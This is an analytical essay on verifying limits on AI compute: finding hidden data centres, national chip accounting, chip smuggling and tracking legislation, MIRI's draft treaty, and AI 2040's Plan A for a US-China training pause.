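Electricity companies have records of smaller users. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Cold stores, some factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern as data centres, and *How to Catch a GPU* cites an official American count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. It also cites estimates of how many ordinary data centres there are worldwide: 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW, which is probably too low, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors could visit all the data centres in the 10 MW estimate within a year or so, but hardly all those above 0.1 MW. They would also need the records from a utility that a cheating government may control.

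Construction companies and equipment suppliers may notice a site before it opens. Chillers and transformers have many legitimate buyers, so an order for them is only a lead. Orders for unusual equipment are better clues. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea only in demanding conditions. Such a site would be much easier to detect during construction than afterwards, by watching the few firms able to make its pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

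### Money and people

The hardware prices in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* imply a cost of roughly $50,000 per H100, including its share of the servers and networking. At that price, a site with 10,000 H100s would cost about $500 million and one with 100,000 about $5 billion, before the building and its power supply. The paper recommends using forensic accounting to trace such spending through company books and bank records. This should work better on companies than on governments, because companies have auditors and governments can have secret budgets. An investigator may also find that a suspicious payment was for something else.

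People who work at a data centre can reveal its location, however small the site is. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If each person who knows about a site independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent with 100 people and 18 per cent with 20. A government that watches its staff closely could make both figures much lower. In Syria, many of the people who knew most began talking only after the government had fallen.

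A bill passed by the US Senate would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Commerce Department would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers would be barred from retaliating. The bill still needed approval from the House of Representatives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would also protect whistleblowers. Rewards will probably attract some false tips, so somebody has to check each reported address before asking for an inspection.

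Interviews are less useful at this stage because inspectors have to know whom to question. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor where AI researchers work, since a hidden project needs skilled staff. Intelligence agencies can use all these sources without the other side's cooperation, but Baker and colleagues point out that such evidence is hard for other countries to verify.

### Why some researchers would track chips

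Scher and Thiergart think inspectors should monitor data centre construction but rely mainly on tracking chips. They doubt that a search for buildings would find every site that matters. A data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide one if it could get the chips.

Their second argument is that a search for buildings would cover many data centres that have nothing to do with AI. When they wrote in 2024, AI used less than a fifth of all data centre power. Some of the other data centres run classified government networks, and no state would want foreign inspectors inside those buildings.

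They also argue that the chips are easier to follow because fewer than 20 plants produce the necessary processors. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. According to the paper, building a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today. If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would only have to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

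The existing stock of chips is large. *How to Catch a GPU* cites figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and matched 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15 per cent of all the chips. It is therefore much easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. But inspectors could ask the known owners where their chips are, and a treaty could require them to answer.

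Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole. By the paper's estimate, investigators could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million, leaving 5 per cent of the world total unaccounted for.

### A national chip account

Inspectors could draw up a balance for a whole country, much as the IAEA does for a plutonium plant:

remainder = chips made + imported − exported − destroyed − declared

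The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a country declares 9.9 million H100-equivalents and inspectors confirm that they are there. The other figures below would come from the records of factories, customs offices and recyclers.

| Entry | H100-equivalents | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Made in the country | 3,000,000 | ±60,000 |
| Imported | 7,500,000 | ±75,000 |
| Exported | −300,000 | ±15,000 |
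| Destroyed | −200,000 | ±40,000 |
| Stock that should exist | 10,000,000 | ±105,000 |
| Declared | −9,900,000 | ±10,000 |
| Remainder | 100,000 | ±106,000 |

If the five errors are independent, their combined margin in thousands is

√(60² + 75² + 15² + 40² + 10²) ≈ 106

The country might therefore have no hidden chips, or about 200,000. If all five errors were in the same direction, the margin would be 200,000 and as many as 300,000 chips could be hidden. This is quite likely if the government is cheating, because it would want every figure to make the remainder look smaller.

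A 1 per cent error in a stock of ten million is 100,000 H100-equivalents, as many as in the whole data centre in the previous section. The inspectors in this example could say that they had no evidence of hidden chips and that the number was unlikely to exceed about 200,000, but not that the declaration was complete. To rule out a hidden site with 10,000 chips from the account alone, they would need a total error below 0.1 per cent, and for 1,000 chips, below 0.01 per cent. Plan A, a proposal for a US-China agreement, aims to track 98.5 per cent of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). That would leave 150,000 out of ten million untracked.

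Serial numbers could make the account much more accurate. Inspectors would compare lists of individual chips rather than totals, without having to convert different models into H100-equivalents. They would also know the last recorded buyer of each missing chip, which is a better lead than a total shortfall.

But serial numbers would not solve the problem of owners destroying items without witnesses, which is familiar from Iraq. If owners scrapped 2 per cent of the ten million chips this way each year, 200,000 chips would become unaccounted for annually.

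### Smuggled, home-made and rented chips

Enforcement of US export controls has produced evidence of how chips go missing. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. In November 2025 it had indicted three Chinese nationals over shipments through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told congressional investigators under oath that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Huang said Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

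It is hard to estimate a total from these cases. The office of the senator who sponsored the whistleblower bill says reports have identified at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At $50,000 a chip, $800 million would buy 16,000 H100s, and each billion dollars in the March case would buy about 20,000. These figures are only rough, because smugglers set their own prices and may sell other models, but they are large enough to matter in an account meant to be accurate to 0.1 per cent.

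A smuggled chip also creates a discrepancy in a country where inspectors may have no right to look. American records might show that the chip went to Malaysia, and Chinese records would not show it. The shortfall would appear only if somebody counted the chips in Malaysia, so a treaty between the United States and China would need the cooperation of other countries.

Export licences are a poor substitute for shipping records. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but that none had shipped as of that month. Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200, one of the approved models. An analyst who counted approvals as imports would have overestimated China's supply by hundreds of thousands of chips.

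Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. Lau and colleagues describe an interim rule of 16 November that addresses the rental of restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later, the Commerce Department put export restrictions on seven companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. China's inventory would omit rented chips abroad even if it listed every chip on Chinese soil. An agreement would have to specify whether the host country or the customer's country must declare them.

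China's own production is growing. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman who opposes new export controls. A 5 per cent error in the half-year figure would be nearly 29,000 chips, although many of them may be less powerful than an H100. Inspectors can't use American sales records to count these chips, so they would need access to Chinese factories and their books.

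ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls China's total an unanswered question and approaches it in two ways. One adds up chips from every source, legal and illegal. The other works out how much compute China would need to train and run the models it has. Inspectors could use the second method to check a declaration, because a country that appears to use more compute than it declares would need to explain the difference. But estimates of what a model needs are rough, and they would not include a model kept hidden from outsiders.

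### Training spread over several sites

Developers usually train their largest models in one or a few data centres, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer before combining results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. They think a state determined to break an agreement would accept the extra cost, even if it were 30 per cent.

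*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates training on much smaller groups of chips. It finds that a developer could exceed existing and proposed limits on training without owning any cluster large enough to need registration, though efficiency falls sharply in the largest runs. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments on smaller models, so its results for larger ones are uncertain. The paper recommends basing the registration requirement on a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

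Spreading chips across many small sites is a serious problem for a search based on buildings, because every site may be too small for satellites to pick out reliably. It is less of a problem for a national chip account, since 100,000 missing chips leave the same remainder whether they are in one building or twenty. But the account would have to include small clusters. If an agreement exempted them from declaration, their owners could lawfully hold chips that inspectors knew nothing about.

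### Location tracking and the Chip Security Act

A chip could also report roughly where it is. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which servers around the world send the chip a challenge and time its reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, which identifies the chip. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 km. This can show that a chip is in the wrong part of the world, but it can't locate the building. If somebody extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place, so the method needs better protection against tampering than existing chips are likely to have.

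The US Congress has been considering such a requirement since supporters introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Supporters say the bill mandates location verification, but ZDNet Korea notes that the committee's version does not require companies to build in tracking technology or a remote off switch. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips.

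The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has since announced it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, which suggests that at least some checks are practical.

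*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the part of the committee's text that would allow "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before the auditors came unless the visits were random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, since a week's notice was enough to clear out the 250 surplus servers in the earlier example. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its rules, which the text doesn't prevent. It would have up to a year after the law took effect to start requiring security measures.

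The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act in November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December Congress was still considering the Act, along with other chip bills (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). The committee's text would cover only chips that leave the United States or move within and between foreign countries. A treaty would also have to cover chips in American data centres and those that Chinese companies make.

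### How much a state could hide, and for how long

Published estimates of hidden compute are rough. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could detect most unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If a government tried to hide sites, inspectors could not rule out ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the paper considers 100,000 difficult to conceal. Investigators might fail to trace about a million chips worldwide, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That cluster is probably far smaller, because the untraced chips must have many different owners.

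The paper does not estimate how long a site could stay hidden. Iraq concealed a biological weapons programme for four years while inspectors were working in the country, but a hidden data centre could finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in much less time. At the speed assumed in the previous section, the run would take 58 days on 100,000 H100s and about 19 months on 10,000.

If intelligence agencies had a 30 per cent chance of finding a given site in any year, they would have only about a 6 per cent chance of finding the larger site during its 58-day run. The chance would rise to about 45 per cent if they could also have noticed it during 18 months of construction. The smaller site would be exposed for longer while training, but it would be harder to spot. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why records of construction and chip purchases are valuable. A verifier who waits for training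 to start may have only weeks to find the building, obtain an inspection and get inside.

Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. If that continued, two years from now 100,000 unexplained chips could train a model that takes 900,000 today.

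## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. In November 2025, four of its researchers, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta, wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join. Because inspectors cannot visit every building that might contain hidden chips, the search would stop at clusters equivalent to 16 H100s. The authors call most of their numbers best guesses.

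MIRI's preliminary version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a more centralised international authority. The November draft leaves much of the checking to the American and Chinese governments. A new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, would collect declarations and coordinate inspections.

### What the draft would ban

Members would promise not to develop artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test a model for that ability until the model exists, and by then it may be too late. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the draft limits compute instead because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

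Anyone could carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without permission. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the government concerned would first have to report the code, the data and the expected total. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. Larger runs would be illegal, except for some purposes, such as medicine and self-driving cars. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

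The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. By MIRI's count, 50 to 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake. It concedes that even this limit is risky, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need.

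Because better algorithms would weaken any such limit, the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and be stationed inside some companies. The institute admits that this ban would be much harder to verify than the limits on chips, because a small project might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

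### Deadlines for declaring chips

The draft sets a time limit for each step.

| Duty | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Declare all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and move them into monitored facilities | 120 days after the agreement takes effect |
| Update the register of clusters | At least every 90 days |
| Announce a planned transfer of AI chips | At least 14 days before the transfer |
| Answer another member's concern | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain |
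| Open a suspected site | 24 hours after the council orders an inspection |

The register would record the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely.

The draft would give states 120 days to declare their chips, four times as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention gives them to declare their weapons. In that time, the crew that removes 50 servers a day could take away 6,000 servers, holding 48,000 chips. The draft forbids owners to hide chips or split up clusters before the deadline, but inspectors would have trouble proving a violation unless they knew what had been there before. The authors expect governments to start tracking each other's large clusters before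 the agreement takes effect, and to compare declarations with several years of sales records.

The rules for later changes are stricter. The technical body would have to approve every transfer and could send inspectors to watch it, so moving servers unannounced would itself be a violation. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction. This would prevent a repeat of 1991, when Iraq destroyed weapons without witnesses.

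### Why the line is at 16 chips

The authors assume that an H100 works at half its 8-bit peak speed, or about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them need

10^22 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

to reach the lower limit, and 100 times as long, or two years, to reach the upper one. An owner could therefore break the reporting rule with an undeclared cluster in about a week, but would have to run it for two years to complete a banned training run.

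Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold would affect few private individuals. A lower threshold would affect more hobbyists and be harder to enforce, although the authors think governments might eventually have to lower it to eight. They think finding clusters may already become quite difficult below 100 chips, and MIRI says that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

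One reader thought the limit of 16 H100s was too strict and suggested about 64. The largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which by the reader's calculation would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years. One of the authors replied that their limits differed mainly because they disagreed about how much training was safe. Someone who would permit today's largest models has no reason to worry about 16 chips, but someone who wants to stop at 10^24 FLOP does, since 64 H100s would reach that total in six months.

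### Declaring the largest sites first

As an alternative to a single deadline, the commentary suggests giving states 10 days to declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 days for those with more than 10,000, and so on. An appendix sets out a faster timetable for bringing clusters under monitoring. The last column of the table below shows how long the smallest cluster in each group would take to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP.

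| H100-equivalents | Under monitoring by | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The smallest cluster in each group would come under monitoring at about the time it could finish a banned run, or slightly before. Larger clusters could finish one before monitoring began. A cluster of 900 H100s needs 13 days per run, so if the authorities found it only on day 100, its owner could have completed seven runs.

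The authors point out that stages would also give states more opportunity to hide chips. But on the first day, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips, and aircraft would monitor for suspicious activity. At those sites, an owner would have hours, rather than 120 days, to remove hardware.

The institute expects most chips to be secured quickly because it believes relatively few facilities hold them. But outsiders have located only a small share of the world's chips, so inspectors would rely heavily on owners and intelligence agencies to find the rest.

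The appendix also gives reason to doubt the main deadline. The treaty text requires a complete register within 120 days, but the appendix allows two years for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips. A government might miss some of these clusters at first without being dishonest or especially careless, so an early omission would be weaker evidence of cheating.

### Continuous monitoring at declared sites

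The draft requires continuous monitoring at every cluster a state has declared, because a register updated every 90 days would not reveal a run that a large data centre can finish in an afternoon. The technical body could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors would have some of them rerun. The technical body could also slow the links between chips to prevent large training runs.

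There are precedents for putting inspectors permanently inside private businesses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors present.

If the technical body decided that it could not verify what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This rule is demanding because several of the technical verification methods are still prototypes. The paper estimates that secure on-chip controls need another two to five years of development, and that fitting them to existing chips might take one or two more. When the first registers were due, many data centres would have to rely on people, cameras and slow cables, or shut down.

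Military and intelligence data centres could have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks. The institute included this exception to make the agreement acceptable to governments, and acknowledges that it could look unfair. The exception also creates an obvious place to hide a forbidden run, so the automated checks there would have to be especially good.

Monitoring would be easiest if inspectors only had to distinguish training from inference, but a sufficiently capable existing model could help build a better one by answering researchers' questions. The authors wrote in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to do this to a substantial degree, and warned that monitoring would get harder the longer governments waited. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about such an agreement, Scher acknowledged that it is difficult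 to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

### An inspection needs both governments' approval

For suspected sites, the draft borrows the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member could request one based on credible information about dangerous AI activity, but an Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or of a friendly country. Under the Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's council votes to stop it.

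MIRI wanted the council to reflect that no agreement can work without these two countries, and to be small enough to act quickly. It also expects each country to run its own verification effort and not depend on the technical body. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the consensus rule.

A veto would give the other side only weak evidence of cheating, because an honest government might also refuse in order to protect military secrets. The accuser would then have to rely on satellites, spies and pressure.

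If a member had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, that pressure could include sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage of the facilities or attacks on them. The member would not need the council's permission first. The United States could therefore bomb a building in China that it could not inspect without China's consent. The council would review an attack afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the attacker could presumably block a finding against itself. This part of the draft makes attack easier than inspection, when an agreement meant to prevent a war over AI should do the opposite.

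One remedy would be to copy the Convention and exclude the accused country from the vote. In a council of two, the accuser would then decide alone, and might demand inspections just to learn its rival's secrets. As a safeguard, the draft would not require any country to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors, chosen from lists that the technical body prepared beforehand.

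The quota of 20 inspections a year is close to the 18 that New START allowed, but New START's inspections took place at declared bases. Inspectors would need 50 years to visit all 1,000 buildings that the satellite search wrongly flagged in the earlier example. They would have to reserve the quota for places where other evidence already pointed to a hidden cluster.

### What could disappear in 24 hours

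A country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site once the council ordered an inspection. The United States and China would have more warning, because each sits on the council and would learn of a request before the vote, and the draft sets no deadline for voting. If the accuser had first asked for an explanation, the accused country could take five days to give one. Together with the 24 hours, that would give it six days, enough for the usual crew to remove 300 servers with 2,400 chips.

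During the final 24 hours, a member's officials could watch the site and search any people or vehicles leaving it. This is stricter than the Convention, under which inspectors may not search people. These measures would matter most at small sites. In a day, the crew could remove 50 servers containing 400 chips. That would leave a 10,000-chip site with 96 per cent of its chips, enough to prove a violation even if nobody watched the gate, but it could empty a 400-chip site. 400 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

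The checks would work only if trustworthy officials arrived in time. A cluster just over the limit fits in three servers, which the crew could remove in about an hour and a half. The draft does not specify which country's officials would guard the exits or how soon they must arrive. If the accused government's own police guarded them, a government that was cheating could have the police let the servers out.

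Searching vehicles would not protect data, and the draft has no rule for freezing files or the site's network connection. This gap is less damaging at an undeclared site than at a declared one. An undeclared cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents breaks the agreement whatever it has been computing, so inspectors can establish a violation by finding and counting the chips. They could still fail to learn what the operator had trained and where the model had gone, which may be what governments most need to know.

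### Training on clusters below the limit

If a site has 16 H100s or fewer, its owner may legally leave it undeclared. Counting the chips there would not be enough to show a violation, so inspectors would need data showing that the site was part of something larger.

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* described how a violator could exploit this by training one model across many such sites. The draft already prohibited such training, but if inspectors found one site, its owner could deny wrongdoing.

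MIRI responded by changing the definition of a cluster that a state must declare, which had originally counted only computing speed. A cluster now also qualifies if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of combined memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The 80-gigabyte version of NVIDIA's older A100 has as much memory as an H100 but only about a third of the speed, so the change lowers the number of them allowed in an undeclared cluster from roughly 50 to 16.

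MIRI estimates from a simulation of distributed training that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and forces the violator to use five times as many sites. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. The estimates are uncertain, but the change would plausibly make the training harder to hide, because more sites mean more purchases to disguise and more people who know about it.

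MIRI is less convincing when it suggests that the United States and China could find such a network through random inspections. Under the draft, a challenge inspection requires credible information and the approval of both governments. Even if inspectors reached one of the sites, they would have to connect it to the others through its network traffic, which the operator could disguise. An operator with 24 hours' notice could also delete the software and records that show what the chips were doing.

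### Whistleblowers

MIRI's draft therefore relies heavily on whistleblowers. It would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, along with their families and close associates. Members could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for reporting in good faith, and any confidentiality agreement that forbade a report would be void. Other countries would offer them asylum, travel documents and help leaving safely. Nuclear safeguards contain no explicit protections of this kind.

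The authors considered adding payments but left them out because a government might object to foreigners paying its citizens to betray it. They hope that people working on a secret project would fear superintelligence themselves and want to stop it.

MIRI thinks a violator could never be sure that nobody in a network of tens of thousands of sites would talk. That is probably true, but a violator may need secrecy for only a few months. Fear can also keep people quiet for a long time, as it did with Syria's former weapons experts. A government willing to hide a data centre would probably punish an informer too, and a rule making that punishment another violation would hardly deter it.

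Two of the draft's rules also conflict. The technical body would have to protect a whistleblower's identity but also pass everything it learned about compliance, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer told the technical body about a hidden cluster in China, the Chinese government would receive the report. Even without a name, details of the building might show who wrote it, and the government would have a chance to move the chips. The engineer would do better to go directly to the Americans, which the draft also allows. Letting the technical body withhold a report from the accused government could fix this.

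### Joining and leaving

The authors believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, though better algorithms or new development methods could undermine it. They also accept that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

Readers also objected that a ban on AI research would slow the work needed to make AI safe, because researchers learn more from studying capable systems. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but the technical body would decide on them, and either council member could veto its decision.

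The other objection was that no superpower would accept the terms for leaving. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its AI clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. A co-author replied that they had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and imagined leaders signing only if they were already very worried about superintelligence. North Korea gave three months' notice of leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and kept its reactor. Twelve months' notice would help only if the departing government still let inspectors in, or if others were prepared to force it to comply.

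MIRI envisions governments adopting the agreement in stages. They would begin by tracking chips at home and sharing limited information. The United States and China would then periodically tell each other about their most important AI systems and the hardware behind them, and give notice of major training runs. They would test verification methods together before accepting binding limits. Several years of voluntary declarations might therefore come before the first compulsory inspection. During that time, each country could check the other's declarations against its own intelligence, while neither yet had much to gain from lying.

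## AI 2040's Plan A and the prospects of a US-China agreement

MIRI's draft would halt the most advanced AI development for as long as the agreement lasted, while Plan A would pause it and then let it resume under joint American and Chinese supervision. Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit. The scenario describes, year by year, how the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and five of its authors put the chance of it happening at between 3 and 15 per cent.

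### A year of declarations

In the story, as *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes it, the American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. The owners of major data centres then publicly declare their large purchases, and their suppliers, including the chip factories, declare their large sales. The search starts with the biggest buyers. Hamamoto wrote the article with AI assistance and later corrected several figures against the original.

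| Step | Compute it would account for |
|---|---|
| First declarations | Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million |
| Within a year | Every company with more than 0.001 per cent of world compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, worth $18 million |
| Satellite search | Half of the 1 per cent of compute sales that records cannot trace to a final location |
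| Cash rewards and amnesty | Some of the remaining 0.5 per cent |

In the scenario, each side is confident by the end of the year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute. Scott Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, gives the share of chips tracked as 98.5 per cent in his blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

These small percentages represent many chips because the scenario assumes that the world will have far more compute by 2029. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 per cent of the total, the total is 280 million, and the last 0.5 per cent is 1.4 million. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 1.4 million H100s could complete the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about four days. One project would be unlikely to control them all, because many would be smuggled or discarded chips with different owners.

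Each side also sends inspectors to the other's sites, but Hamamoto gives no notice period for these visits. A few days' notice might work for today's hardware but could be much too long by 2029, because newer chips will be more powerful. The crew that removes 50 servers a day would need 25 days to clear 10,000 H100s and a week to clear 2,800. If one chip in 2029 does the work of ten H100s, a site with 2,800 H100-equivalents would have only 35 servers, which the crew could remove in less than a day.

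While the counting goes on, both governments stop all new training runs. Companies can keep running existing models, and each side installs devices in the other's data centres to check that nobody is training new ones. The pause begins before these devices are in place, so for the first months inspectors could count chips but would have little way of knowing what the chips were computing. A government that wanted to train one last model in secret would have its best opportunity then, and a site with 100,000 H100s can complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 28 hours.

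Most other countries would join by the end of 2029, and training would resume in 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, owners would by then have moved nearly all their chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other side may audit. Auditors in the chip factories would make sure new chips went there too. The two governments would set a ceiling on how capable new models could be and raise it together, then pause again in 2035, when AI matches top human experts.

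### What the monitored sites would install

During the pause, the equipment has to allow inference while preventing training. A rack of AI servers normally connects to two networks. The faster one carries the updates that chips exchange during training, and the slower one carries users' questions and the model's answers. The AI Futures Project would remove the faster network, which resembles the cable limits that Scher and Thiergart proposed. Inspectors would also have to limit the slower network, because in modern data centres it is fast enough to be useful for training.

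A full update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, is a terabyte. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second per rack, sending that update would take 28 hours, whereas developers normally exchange updates every few seconds.

A violator could compress the updates and send them less often. Covenant-72B, a much smaller model, was trained with updates compressed about 146-fold and sent every 30 training steps. For a trillion parameters at four bytes each, the compressed update would be about 27 gigabytes. If each step took ten seconds, a rack would compute for five minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending the update. Training would be about ten times slower but still possible. Nobody knows whether such heavy compression works for the largest models spread across thousands of racks.

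The project therefore also suggests wiping each rack's memory at intervals and reloading only approved models. Frequent enough wipes would erase most of a rack's training progress before the rack could send it out. In a first test, the engineering firm Amodo Design needed about 24 hours to prove that it had wiped one rack, and it left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped. Keeping storage drives outside the racks would remove much of that problem and might cut the time to under an hour. Plan A would add network taps and recomputation to check that what leaves a rack is the output of an approved model.

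### Two views of what is ready

Alexander writes that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, and that he has recommended grants to organisations working on it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives a less encouraging picture, based on the project's own assessment. He reports that many essential systems do not exist yet. The project rates core work on physical inspection, side-channel protection, reporting integrity and large-scale monitoring as "not started" or "not on track". (A side channel is an unintended leak of information, for example through power use or timing.)

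Both accounts could be right, because engineers might build a working device in two years if somebody funded them now. But in the scenario, Friedman counts about three years between immature prototypes and worldwide enforcement, and manufacturing and installation would take up part of that time. The two governments would also have to inspect each other's devices for hidden flaws, which could take longer than making them.

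In the meantime, inspectors could count chips and install cameras, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. This would help with the 2029 inventory but much less with the training pause. *Executive summary*, a guide to the plan by the pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1, reports that Plan A's authors accept that slow progress on verification would make the plan riskier and more expensive, but would still prefer it to the present race.

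### Trusting the first declarations

Alexander calls the agreement "trustless", meaning that each side would benefit even if it expected the other to cheat whenever it could. Friedman objects that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of compute, along with the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes.

Plan A has both buyers and sellers of chips make declarations. This is a good check when the two are in rival countries. If an American company sold 20,000 chips to a Chinese one, the Chinese buyer could not hide them unless the American seller also lied. The check is much weaker when a Chinese factory sells to a Chinese ministry, since the government can tell both what to write. Auditors in the factory could prevent this for new chips, but they would arrive too late to see where earlier chips went.

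AI 2040 also argues that hidden chips would matter less over time. It projects that the world will have 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034. Even if China had hidden 5 per cent of the 2029 total, or 14 million, that would be only about 0.02 per cent of the world's compute five years later. This argument assumes that the hidden chips would never become enough to train something dangerous by themselves.

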